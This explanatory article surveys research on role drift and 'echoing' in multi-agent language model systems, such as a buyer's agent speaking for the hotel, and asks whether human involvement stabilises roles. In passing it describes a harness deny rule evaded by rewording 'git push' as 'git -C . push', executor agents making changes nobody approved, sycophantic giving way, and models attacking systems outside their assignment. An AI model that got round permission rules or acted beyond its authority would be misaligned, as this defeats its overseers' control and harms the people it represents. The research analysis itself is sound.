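# Role drift and stability in multi-agent language model systems, and the part played by human involvement

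## Assigned roles, role drift and kinds of human involvement

In a multi-agent language model system, several language models, called agents, work on a task by exchanging messages, each with its own job. In a programming team, one agent may plan the work while another writes the code and a third checks it. In an automated purchase, one agent bargains for the buyer and another for the seller. Over a long exchange, an agent sometimes stops doing its own job and starts doing another agent's. For example, the buyer's agent may begin to talk like a salesman, or the checker may begin to draw up plans. Researchers call this role drift. One proposed explanation is that no person was there to keep the conversation on course.

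### How an agent is built

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, usually with tools, under standing instructions. A language model takes in text and returns text that plausibly continues it. It becomes an agent when a program calls it repeatedly and acts on what it returns. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness, which is the code around it. The harness sends the model some text, and the model returns either a message or a request to use a tool, for example to search a price list or make a booking. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

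Those instructions sit in the system prompt, a block of text that the harness places before everything else on each call. The developer usually defines the agent's role there, meaning its identity, its aims and the functions it may perform. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) gave their negotiating agents a statement of identity, a list of instructions and a private scoring rule. Under this rule, a customer's agent gained a point for every dollar it stayed below budget.

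The messages exchanged so far and the results of tool calls follow the system prompt. All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can read in one call. The model retains nothing between calls, so it must read its role again each time, from a prompt that stays the same length while the rest of the text grows. A 300-word role description is most of the text at the start, but only about 6% after thirty messages of 150 words each. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation and hypothesized that the growing text outweighs the original prompt.

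### Written roles and enforced roles

A prompt only influences what the model writes, while a permission is a rule that the harness applies to the model's requests, whatever the model has written. Anthropic explains this difference in its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent. Users can allow a tool, forbid it, or require their own approval each time. The harness checks prohibitions first, then approval rules, then allowances, so a narrow allowance cannot override a broad prohibition. If a user forbids a tool entirely, the harness generally removes it from the model's context window.

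Permissions can enforce part of an agent's role. A harness may include a policy that sets which tools and resources each agent can use, as in the formal definition in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026). A verifier without write access, for example, cannot rewrite the code it is checking, even if its conversation drifts from that role. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that natural-language instructions are not enough to ensure safety in fields such as finance and healthcare, and describes permission tiers that range from reading files to changing live systems.

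Such rules have gaps. A Claude Code rule against commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, does not catch the same command written as "git -C . push". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) also distinguishes permissions from sandboxing, which restricts access to files and networks at a lower level. A program inside a working sandbox can still delete something it had no authority to delete, and an approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

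Ordinary rules about tools leave a bigger gap for roles, because much of a role consists of talk, and such rules do not stop an agent from conceding a price. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent only its own side's tools, yet some customer agents began to speak for the seller.

### Teams, opposing parties and simulated people

Role drift means different things depending on why the agents are talking. In a team with a shared goal, agents split one job between them and often read the same conversation. An agent in such a team drifts when it acts beyond its authority. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) defines each role as a contract of required and forbidden acts, and gives the example of an executor that changes something nobody approved. This is drift even if the change is a good one.

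Other agents represent opposing parties, such as a guest and a hotel. Each has private information and aims that partly conflict with the other's. If the guest's agent drifts towards the hotel's side, the guest gets a worse deal. Others simulate people, such as patients or members of a community, for research. If a simulated patient starts talking like a physician, researchers can no longer learn much about patients from it.

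Role boundaries are less clear in some arrangements than in others. A planner and a critic on the same team both have good reason to discuss evidence, and Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that ordinary knowledge-sharing between a doctor and a patient can look like crossing roles. Any figure for drift therefore depends on where someone decides a role ends.

### Role drift, persona drift and goal drift

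Role drift occurs when an agent departs from its assigned role during a run, whether or not the task still succeeds. Persona drift is a change in the character or manner a model presents. Goal drift is a departure from the overall objective, and it can happen while the agent keeps its role.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Marta wants a hotel room in Lisbon for at most 150 euros a night. Her agent, instructed to be brief and formal, negotiates with the hotel's agent.

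- If her agent writes "we can offer you late checkout for another 20 euros", it has taken the hotel's side of the counter. This is role drift, and specifically echoing, in which an agent takes on its conversation partner's role.
- If it turns chatty and scatters exclamation marks but goes on bargaining for Marta, only the persona has drifted.
- If it goes on comparing the cancellation terms of rooms it has already ruled out until the last suitable room is gone, it has lost the goal, though it never spoke as anyone but the customer's agent.

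*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in a team, where a verifier rejects one adequate answer after another. The verifier is following its role of admitting only answers beyond doubt, but so strictly that it can turn a successful run into a failed one.

Not all authors use these terms this way. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* defines persona drift as divergence from an assigned role, which would also cover Marta's echoing agent. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) uses "role drift" for a change that training produces, before any run begins.

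The failures also tend to occur together. In a pilot study of 200 conversations among ten agents, *Drift No More* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.78 between drift from the task and drift from the role, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, so the figure may not hold for other models. But it suggests that a researcher trying to count one kind of drift will often count some of another.

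### Grounding, steering and oversight

People can be involved in such a conversation in different ways. One is human grounding, in which a person supplies facts, reactions and wishes as a participant. For example, the hotel's agent might offer Marta a cheap room on the fourth floor of a building without a lift. Her agent has no instructions about stairs, so it asks her. She answers that she has a bad knee and that her train gets in at eleven at night.

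A few messages later, her agent assures the hotel's agent that a late arrival will be no trouble "at our front desk". Marta, who is reading along, writes, "You are booking for me. Ask them whether anyone is at the desk at eleven." This is an example of human steering, which means correcting or redirecting agents while they are working.

The agents then settle on a ground-floor room at 148 euros. The harness holds the booking for Marta's approval. She sees that the rate is non-refundable and refuses, because she may have to change her dates. This is human oversight, which covers monitoring, review, approval and veto.

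All of this could happen in ten minutes with one person, and people in the field would call all of it having a human in the loop, but there is no reason to expect each intervention to affect roles in the same way. The news about Marta's knee comes from outside the two agents' conversation but doesn't include whom her agent represents. Her correction restates the role explicitly. Her veto stops a bad booking but comes too late to prevent any drift that preceded it.

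*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between people who supply information, people who give feedback and people who take control when the stakes are high. It also separates feedback given before, during and after the task. Another variable is the human participation level, meaning how much initiative and authority a person has in a run. Marta could have typed in her budget and left the agent to negotiate, or she could have led the negotiation herself and used the agent to draft her messages.

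### How researchers measure drift

Researchers usually give a transcript and a description of the roles to another language model, which labels each turn or conversation as in role or out of role. This model judge can label thousands of conversations, and researchers check it by asking people to label a sample. Shekkizhar and colleagues checked 150 conversations, about half of which the judge had flagged, and found that the judge agreed with the human reviewers on 91.1% of the 150.

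That agreement is a good result, but the reviewers worked from the same written criteria as the judge. It shows that the judge applies the definition much as people would, not that the definition picks out the right behaviour. The measured rate of echoing also depends heavily on the choice of judge. When the same researchers compared four models as judges on a sample of conversations, the share labelled as echoing ranged from 28.0% to 46.2%. A gap of 18 points could hide many of the effects that an experiment on human involvement might be designed to detect, and it means that drift rates from studies with different judges are not really comparable.

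Researchers can also ask the agent the same question at regular intervals, such as "whom do you represent?", and watch for the answer to change. This can show roughly when drift sets in. However, an agent that describes its role correctly may not act in it. It may name its client and then give away the client's money in the next message. The question can also remind the agent of its role, unless the researcher asks it on a copy of the conversation. The echoing experiments give some support to both concerns. Echoing fell sharply when agents had to declare their role with every message, so the declaration itself changed their behaviour. Some echoing remained, so some agents presumably declared one role and played another.

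Rule checks search for specific events, such as a tool call outside the agent's permissions, a missing approval, or the words "our hotel" in a message from a customer's agent. They give the same count every time, but they miss violations that no rule covers, such as the reworded "git push", and a rule that matches phrases will flag a customer's agent that is quoting the hotel. When a rule depends on what a message means, such as whether the verifier has started delegating work, a model usually has to classify the message first, so the count includes the model's mistakes even though it looks mechanical.

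### The claim that people stabilise roles

Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute echoing partly to the absence of people. They write that humans "ground and steer" their conversations with agents, and that conversations between agents lack this stabilising influence. But they measured role failure only in conversations between two agents, across 66 configurations, so their experiment could not show how often roles would fail if a person took part. Zou and colleagues go further and claim that human involvement ensures better performance and reliability, but theirs is a position paper that argues from examples in healthcare, finance and software.

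The claim is plausible, since a person who notices that her agent has changed sides will probably object. But a person could also make drift worse. Models tend to agree with and please their users, which is known as sycophancy, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* raises the possibility that this adds to drift. For example, an agent told to be a stubborn negotiator might hold out against another agent but give way to an annoyed human.

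To measure the effect of human involvement, a researcher would run the same agents in the same roles on the same task and change only what the person contributes. The harness also has to stay the same. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary result from OpenAI, specific to one evaluation, that models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and system prompt of a released product. If the version with a person also uses a different harness, the researcher may attribute the harness's effect to the person.

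Replacing one of the two agents with a human would also confound the comparison, because it removes a source of agent-written text for the other agent to imitate and changes the length and style of the messages. A cleaner design keeps both agents and adds a person who only answers factual questions, only makes corrections, or only approves the final step. Each version is compared with a run that has no person in it. Corrections should also be compared with a run in which a script inserts the same reminder at the same point. If the script works as well as the person, the effect comes from the reminder and not from human involvement. At least some of the runs should use real people, because Zou and colleagues warn that models playing the part of users often fail to reproduce how much real people vary.

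### Role adherence, task success and decision quality

The result of such an experiment could depend on what the researcher measures. Role adherence is the share of turns or conversations in which an agent is judged to act within its role. Task success is whether the run achieved its goal, such as booking a room or repairing a fault. Decision quality is whether a consequential choice was sound, given the information available and the interests at stake.

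Task success and role adherence do not always go together. In the echoing experiments, about 93% of runs ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers found the echoing within those completed runs. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* reports a starker case, in which training that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy while the parts of the system abandoned their assigned roles. Shen and colleagues describe the reverse, a verifier that kept to its role while the task was put at risk. Maliha and colleagues, whose method is designed to keep agents in their roles, caution that an output can fit the role perfectly and still be wrong or unsafe.

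Marta's non-refundable room would have been an example of this. Her agent was back in its role by then, the price was within her budget, and the booking would have passed a test of task success. Her veto improved the decision but not role adherence, while her earlier correction may have improved role adherence but not the decision. Researchers who recorded only whether she ended up with a suitable room could not distinguish these effects.

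## A customer agent and a seller agent negotiate alone

### Role flipping in CAMEL

Agents were already swapping roles in 2023, soon after researchers began pairing chat models with each other. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) asked whether a second agent could replace the person who normally steers a chatbot through a task. A person proposed a task, such as building a trading bot, and named two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. One agent then played the user, who gives instructions, and the other played the assistant, who carries them out. Both ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, and worked without further human help.

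In some conversations the assistant suddenly began to give instructions and the user followed them, which Li and colleagues called role flipping. They added "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" to the assistant's system prompt, and their program ended any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction. Ending the conversation limits the damage but does not keep the assistant in its role. The main text gives no rate for flipping, so there is no baseline for later models. CAMEL-AI, the project behind the software, now uses a product description, not a measurement, when it advertises its role-playing agents as "zero-role-flip".

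The pairs still did useful work. Human raters preferred their solutions, as condensed by GPT-4, to single answers from gpt-3.5-turbo in 76.3% of 453 votes. In a negotiation, a role flip might give one side's money to the other, but that risk did not arise here because the two agents shared a goal.

### How the echoing experiment worked

Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce, a business software company, studied agents with opposing interests. They instructed each agent to maximise a private score and not to reveal how that score worked. In the hotel scenario, the hotel's agent gained 10 points for completing a booking and 0.1 points for every dollar of profit. It could look up rooms and prices and make the booking, while the customer's agent had tools for evaluating and saving offers. The two agents had to bargain in ordinary messages, with at most twelve turns each.

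The researchers paired each of 22 customer models with each of three seller models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), making 66 pairings. Some of the 22 were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning a model writes out before it replies. The pairs negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies, and also held a medical consultation with one agent as the doctor and the other as the patient.

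The prompts for the commercial scenarios came in three versions. The minimal version only named the role. The second added what such a customer or seller wants. The third explicitly limited the role, for example by telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success.

The agents held more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o, the judge, marked a conversation as echoing if even one message suited the partner's role better than the agent's own. The echoing rate is therefore the share of conversations with at least one such message, not the share of messages that were out of role.

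### What the lapses looked like, and what they cost

Some lapses were obvious. In one supply negotiation, the seller's agent said it had no details for a type of battery cell in its catalogue. The customer's agent, running on OpenAI's o3, replied with a formal proposal to supply 100,000 of the cells at $3.20 each, even though its role was to buy them.

The hotel transcripts are easier to score, because the paper's appendix gives a scoring rule for a hotel customer. The customer wants a king bed for one night on a budget of $150. The agent gains a point for every dollar below the budget and loses a point for every dollar above it. It also gains 5 points for Wi-Fi, which the customer requires, and 3 points each for breakfast and late checkout, which would be nice to have.

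In one conversation, the hotel's agent offered to add late checkout to a king room with Wi-Fi for another $20, for a total of $160. The customer's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you", and asked whether there was anything else it could help with. The hotel's agent booked the room at $160.

If the printed rule applied to this conversation, the customer's agent would have scored 15 points at $140 without late checkout, with 10 for price and 5 for Wi-Fi. At $160 with late checkout, it scored minus 2, losing 10 points on price and gaining 5 for Wi-Fi and 3 for the checkout. The higher price lowered its score by 20 points, and the late checkout added back only 3.

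That supposition could be wrong, since the paper prints the rule and the transcript separately and the budget may have varied between runs. Even if it is right, echoing may not have caused the whole loss. An agent can accept a poor offer while speaking perfectly well as a customer. Two other hotel transcripts in the same paper, scored by the same rule, show how loosely the two things are connected:

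| Final terms for a king room | Conduct of the customer's agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $160 with Wi-Fi and late checkout | Echoed while accepting the offer | −2 |
| $175 with Wi-Fi and breakfast | Kept its role throughout | −17 |
| $140 with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout | Echoed after the booking | 21 |

The researchers present the $175 booking as an example of an agent keeping its role. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, objected to a price of $170, asked for something better and then accepted $175 with breakfast included. It sounded like a customer throughout but, if its budget was $150, got the worst deal of the three. The agent in the last row began to speak for the hotel, telling its counterpart that "we look forward to welcoming you", but it had already secured its room at $140, so the drift did not affect the price.

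In a car sale, echoing coincided with a discount. The seller's agent had asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent said, as if it worked at the dealership, that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The seller's agent called this a great deal and went to get the paperwork.

The three conversations in the table show that neither an echoing rate nor the completion rate of about 93% measures money lost. A company that monitored only whether bookings were completed would have noticed nothing odd about any of the three. These are selected transcripts, however, so they cannot show that echoing is harmless on average. To estimate its average effect, researchers would have to compare the scores of many echoing and non-echoing conversations between the same models with the same prompts.

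There is also some doubt about what the agent in the $160 booking was doing. The researchers interpret "I've saved that offer for you" as the language of hotel staff. But the customer's agent had a tool for saving offers, and its instructions said it was booking on behalf of a human, to whom the sentence would have been a normal thing to say. Another customer agent, while dealing with a hotel, planned in its written reasoning to "provide these details back to the user". Some of these agents may therefore have mistaken the seller for their own client rather than adopted the seller's role. The judge would have counted either behaviour as echoing.

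### How often it happened

Across the three commercial domains, between 5% and 70% of conversations contained echoing, depending on the customer's model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed most often, in 64% to 73% of conversations depending on the domain. GPT-4.1 stayed between 5% and 13%, and GPT-5 between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o varied much more, from 58% in car sales to 25% in hotel bookings and 17% in supply negotiations.

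If the researchers divided their 2,500 conversations evenly, each customer model had about 28 in each domain. With a sample that small, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points either way. GPT-4o's drop from 58% to 17% is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 25% and 17% could easily be noise.

Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often, in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7% for models that did not. More reasoning made no further difference, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, agents rarely checked whether a reply fitted their role. The researchers note that such text often seems to justify a decision after the fact, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

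The explicit boundary in the third prompt did not eliminate echoing either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed at 64% or above with all three prompts, while OpenAI's models gave mixed results. However, the hotel version of the third prompt told the agent that it was booking a room "for yourself", which contradicted later instructions that it was booking on behalf of a human. A prompt that drew the boundary without confusing the agent about its client might have worked better.

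Customer agents echoed more than seller agents in all three commercial domains. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, since the researchers chose seller models that seldom echoed. But one of those models, GPT-4o, echoed in 58% of car sales when it was the customer, which suggests that echoing depends on the role as well as the model.

In the medical consultation, GPT-5 echoed in 2% of conversations, the Gemini 2.5 models in 15% to 18%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in 30%. None of the other models echoed. In one case, a patient's agent told the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". The researchers suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps keep the agents in their roles. This is possible, but the consultation also differs from a sale in that no money changes hands, the two parties mostly want the same thing, and the line between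 their roles is less clear.

### When the lapses began

On average, the first lapse came at turn 7.6. The researchers see this as a hint that an agent's attention to its instructions weakens as the conversation grows. But these conversations lasted only about nine turns, so the seventh or eighth turn is also roughly when a deal closes. The warning signs on the hotel judge's list include confirming a booking and thanking a guest for choosing the hotel, which an agent has little reason to do before there is a booking.

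The stage of the sale could therefore explain the late onset just as well as the length of the text. To separate the two, researchers could have some pairs settle on a price almost immediately and then discuss other details, while other pairs talk at length before making any offer.

Conversations with echoing were also slightly longer, at 9.6 turns against 8.7. This is hard to interpret, because a longer conversation gives an agent more chances to echo. The models that echoed least, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, do not fit the idea of gradual forgetting, because their lapses came on average around turns 3 and 4. But they echoed so rarely that these averages probably come from only a few conversations.

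### Stating the role in every reply

The most effective remedy was to make the agents state their roles. Each reply had to contain a short description of the agent's role, followed by its message in a separate field. The harness passed only the message to the other agent. Echoing fell to 9% with this format.

The order of the fields is a likely reason. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so each time it started the message, it had just written down who it was.

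The 9% is not directly comparable with the 33% to 38% in the main experiment, because the test of the remedy left out Gemini 2.5, the model that echoed most. Gemini failed to combine this format with tools, so the test covered 24 pairings with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The improvement is still substantial, since GPT-4o had echoed in more than half of its car sales.

In another failed attempt, the harness added a note to an agent's latest message in the conversation history every few turns, reminding the agent of its identity. The agents started to imitate the notes. One customer agent mistakenly told the hotel that "your reservation for Room 103 is confirmed" and then wrote, under a separate heading, that it was a customer agent, without correcting the mistake.

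The researchers describe these failures but do not count them. They conclude that an intervention should come before the drift and not disturb the conversation. Their result is evidence only against placing a reminder inside an agent's own speech, where the agent treats it as a pattern to continue. A separate message from the harness or a person would not have this problem, but the experiment did not test one.

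### How reliable the judge was

The judge raised some false flags and missed some echoing. Human reviewers agreed with 86.7% of its flags, and it caught 95.1% of the conversations in which they saw echoing. The paper says that people reviewed 150 conversations, but these percentages and the overall agreement of 91.1% match a sample of 90, with 30 from each commercial domain. In that sample, the reviewers would have rejected 6 of the judge's 45 flags and found echoing in 2 of the 45 conversations it did not flag.

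If the judge erred at those rates for every model, a reported rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 9%, and a reported 70% to about 62%. The difference between the best and worst models would still be large.

The overall level of echoing is less certain, because it depends heavily on the judge. Of the four judges compared, GPT-4o flagged the fewest conversations and GPT-4.1 the most. The researchers note that their rates, which come from GPT-4o, may therefore be too low. That follows only if the extra flags were correct, and GPT-4.1 may have flagged more harmless sentences. GPT-4o was also a negotiator in 23 of the 66 pairings, although the researchers found similar patterns in the other 43.

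Another limit is that the reviewers were instructed to ignore how the negotiation turned out. By their definition, an agent that gives in to every demand but still speaks as a customer has not echoed.

### Tests on other models

The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and it appears that no one has published a repeat on the frontier models of 2026. The closest independent test is *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), which simulated conversations between a client with a problem and a responder. It paired GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations and compared two ways of presenting the conversation history. In one, the client's agent read a standard transcript with fixed speaker labels. In the other, the harness relabelled each message as either the agent's own or its partner's.

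With the standard transcript, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of the conversations they sampled, depending on the pairing, and with the relabelled history they found none. This is good evidence that echoing also occurs outside Salesforce's setup and that a harness can cause much of it.

Relabelling might not solve the problem in a negotiation. Salesforce's code for the failed reminders searches the history for the agent's own last message under the label that chat models use for their own replies. So the harness already seems to have recorded each agent's history from that agent's side, and the agents still echoed. The roles in Luo and Laban's test were also less distinct than those of a buyer and a seller. The responder had instructions to talk like an ordinary person and not to give structured advice. In one example of echoing, the client suggested drawing up a budget, which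 either party to such a chat might do.

The study's model judge, Qwen-max, flagged echoing in between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations, where the annotators had found none. Errors at that rate could alone produce a rate like the 9% that remained when agents stated their roles, although Salesforce's judge matched its human reviewers more closely.

Researchers have since tested newer models as negotiators, but to study other questions. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 bargain under different rules about what each side may know. Every call states the agent's role and aims, and every reply must follow a fixed format. This setup resembles the remedy that worked for echoing, so a low rate of drift there would not show that newer models keep their roles in free conversation.

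*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests each model as both a buyer and a seller, which the echoing experiment did not do. Nearly all the models captured more of the surplus (the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept) as sellers than as buyers. Part of the reason is that they walked away more often as sellers. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.7 reached one 99.8% of the time as a buyer and 96.5% as a seller. If models give way more easily as buyers, that would fit the higher echoing rates of customer agents. But a buyer that gives way easily is still acting as a buyer, and each model kept the same general bargaining style in both roles.

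A third study also shows that agents can close nearly every deal and still lose much of the value. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more than 98% of pairs reached an agreement, and the agreements captured about 95% of the possible value. But they took about three rounds, where ideally rational bargainers would have needed one or two. After accounting for this delay, only about 66% of the possible value remained.

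### No person in either seat

The researchers could only infer that people stabilise such conversations, because every pairing in the echoing experiment had a model on both sides. They also offer another explanation for echoing, in which the absence of people matters less. Models learn mostly to serve customers, so playing the customer is unfamiliar to them. If this is the main cause, putting a human clerk at the hotel desk might change little, because the customer's agent would still be in an unfamiliar role. A human clerk should help a great deal if the main cause is instead that two models reinforce each other's mistakes. The experiment's results fit both explanations because no human played the clerk.

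In the car sale, the customer's agent began to speak for the dealership, and the seller's agent went along with it. The inference is attractive because a human salesman would probably have asked what was going on, though he might also have accepted the $35,000 without asking.

Some evidence suggests that a partner's behaviour affects how well an agent keeps to its role, though not always in the same direction. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tested pairs of models that talk aloud, in roles such as doctor and patient, and in some runs instructed one partner to keep wandering off the subject. With the wandering partner, role adherence scores fell from 0.51 to 0.29 for a model called PersonaPlex but rose from 0.68 to 0.83 for another, Raon, where higher scores mean better adherence. Both partners were models here too, but the result makes it risky to assume that a change of partner,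 including a change to a human one, would affect all agents alike.

Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, an undated company post about deals between agents, describes a more alarming failure than most of the published transcripts do. A customer's agent tries to return a pair of shoes that don't fit, but ends up agreeing that the customer should keep them and still pay a restocking fee. The post attributes this to models being so accommodating that they agree with each other endlessly. Much of the harm in this story comes from the agent giving in, which the echoing rates don't measure unless the agent also starts to speak for the shop. Salesforce sells software for building agents and is planning products to address the problem, so it has a commercial interest in how serious the problem appears.

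Among other measures, the post proposes that people check agreements before they take effect and that high-stakes deals automatically go to human review. Reviewing the result this way could have stopped the $160 booking. But a reviewer who saw only the final terms could not have known that the agent had begun to talk like the hotel. With a budget of $150, she would have had more reason to reject the $175 room, which came from the agent that never left its role.

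## Models talking only to other models

Agents also drift in model-only conversations that don't involve buying and selling, and researchers have offered four explanations. An agent's instructions may influence it less as the conversation grows. The agent may lose track of who said what. It may fall back into the role of helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play. Or the models may draw each other away from their assigned roles. All four could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about whether involving a person would reduce the drift.

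### Fading instructions

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt by having two copies of the same model talk to each other. Each copy had its own prompt. For example, one might be told to always reply in French, and the other to be very happy and respond with lots of joy. Each conversation lasted eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round.

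At every round, the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with a test question and had the agent answer it. The real conversation then continued without the question. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French. Scoring with a program avoids the disagreements between model judges that make echoing rates so uncertain.

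In 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen and must have picked up from the partner's messages. The prompts covered languages, answer formats and facts to remember as well as characters, so the experiment measured more than role drift.

The proposed cause involves how a model distributes attention across tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model produces the next token, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share of attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

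For example, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each message has 200, and an attention head spreads its attention evenly across all of them. The prompt gets 33% of the attention after one message (100 of 300 tokens) and 6% after eight (100 of 1,700).

Li and colleagues tracked one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, through 12 conversations. The share of attention on the prompt stayed roughly level while the agent wrote a message, then dropped sharply between one of its messages and the next, when the partner's words came in. If attention were spread evenly, the share would have fallen with every new token, including those the agent itself wrote.

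The researchers explain this pattern with an idealised mathematical model. A language model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they assume that a prompt's tokens point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. With further assumptions about the language model's internal calculations, they prove that the agent's own text stays approximately within this cone. The partner's text can point in other directions and widen the cone. If this is right, the prompt's influence weakens mainly because of what the partner says, and much less because of what the agent writes.

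However, the evidence that falling attention causes drift is weak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a correlation between the two, and they observed it in models of different sizes. Their remedy, split-softmax, comes closer to a test because it directly raises the prompt's share of attention. It replaces a share of π with π to the power of *k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so the total stays 1. With *k* at 0.5, a share of 6% becomes about 24%.

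Split-softmax reduced drift, and so did repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages. Both also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test, and the loss grew as the researchers applied either method more strongly. For the same loss in accuracy, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions as repetition did, and it took up no extra space in the context window.

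The timing of the benefit fits poorly with the theory that attention decay causes drift. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in a conversation, when attention had decayed little, but repetition worked better later. Raising the prompt's share of attention may therefore make a model follow the prompt more closely in general, which would reduce drift whatever its cause.

Later studies support the observation more clearly than the explanation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that several kinds of model comply less with instructions as conversations lengthen, and Patel and colleagues (2026), who argue that attention mechanisms cannot increase their focus on a task when distractions accumulate. But *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long programming sessions, reports that replacing the transcript with a shorter summary did not reliably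 reset persona drift. If length were the main cause, the summary should have helped, although it might also have preserved the drifted manner.

### Confusion about who is speaking

Chat models are trained on conversations in which every message is labeled "user" or "assistant" and the model always writes the assistant's messages. A conversation between two agents does not fit this format, because both agents write as the assistant. If the harness gives both agents the same transcript with the same labels, at least one of them will receive its partner's messages labeled as its own.

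One of Luo and Laban's three hypotheses about drift and echoing is that message labels can lead a model to take on the other speaker's role. For example, a model playing a client seeking advice might receive the responder's advice under the label it associates with its own messages, and then continue giving advice.

This is why they had the harness relabel each agent's history from that agent's point of view, without changing the words or their order. After this change, human annotators no longer found any echoing.

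Luo and Laban also measured a less obvious kind of drift. Before the conversation and at set points during it, they asked the client's agent what values guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. They asked in a separate call to keep the questions out of the conversation. They compared each later answer with the one given before the conversation, using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so a score of 0 means the lists point in exactly the same direction.

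The test used 50 personas, with three conversations for each and at most 20 messages per conversation. Relabelling reduced drift in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three models and three questions. The largest reduction, in GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, was 0.042, or three quarters of a standard deviation. The reduction in Qwen-Plus's answers about motivation was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

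Relabelling therefore reduced echoing much more than it reduced drift in how the agents described themselves. Some of the remaining drift may be harmless. A client who has just had a useful talk about money might reasonably answer a question about stress differently, and the score would count this as drift.

The relabelling experiment shows that labels matter, but not exactly why. Luo and Laban point out that clear labels could also weaken the effects behind their other two hypotheses, the pull towards the assistant role and the mutual influence between agents. Confusion about the speaker can't fully explain echoing, since Salesforce's agents seem to have had correct labels and still echoed.

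### The pull back to the assistant role

Luo and Laban, like the Salesforce researchers, suspect that training models to serve makes it hard for them to play a client. They suggest that the model tends to "snap back" to helping, especially in a long conversation. This would fit the finding that customer agents echo more than seller agents.

It remains a conjecture, because Luo and Laban did not vary how the models were trained, but the conversation in which a client suggested drawing up a budget is weak evidence for it. The client, who was supposed to be overwhelmed by financial planning, ended up telling the responder "You've got this" and "I'm here for you." The responder was instructed not to be overly supportive or therapeutic, so the client's tone more likely came from its training than from its partner.

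Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the models were trained. They wanted models to play a patient, a student and an ordinary conversation partner, partly to help train automated counsellors and teachers. Simulated patients make poor practice material if they are "instantly cured", going from severe depression to cheerfulness after a few kind words. The researchers attribute these sudden recoveries partly to training that makes models helpful and cheerful.

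Before any new training, the researchers used a model to judge how often an agent's lines were consistent with its assigned persona, and how often they were consistent with everything the agent had said before. In open-ended conversation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62% on the first measure and 99% on the second. The agent seems to have settled into a different character and stayed there, even though every call reminded it of its role and the researchers regenerated replies in which it forgot the role.

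They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever the judge found a line consistent with the persona. Compared with the original model, consistency rose by 59% in open-ended conversation, 38% for the patient and 21% for the student. It also stayed high in longer conversations of up to 60 turns.

This counts against a strong version of the fading-instructions account, in which a growing transcript makes drift inevitable. The trained model has the same attention mechanism as before and processes equally long transcripts, yet it keeps its role much better.

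The result is less direct evidence for a pull towards the assistant role. Practice in a role would probably help a model stay in it, whatever had been drawing the model out. The scores also count departures from the persona without recording what the agent turned into. A better test would classify what drifting agents turn into and compare a chat model with a version from before its developers trained it as an assistant.

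*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that some models also drift in the opposite direction, away from the assistant persona, in therapy-like and philosophical conversations with a simulated user.
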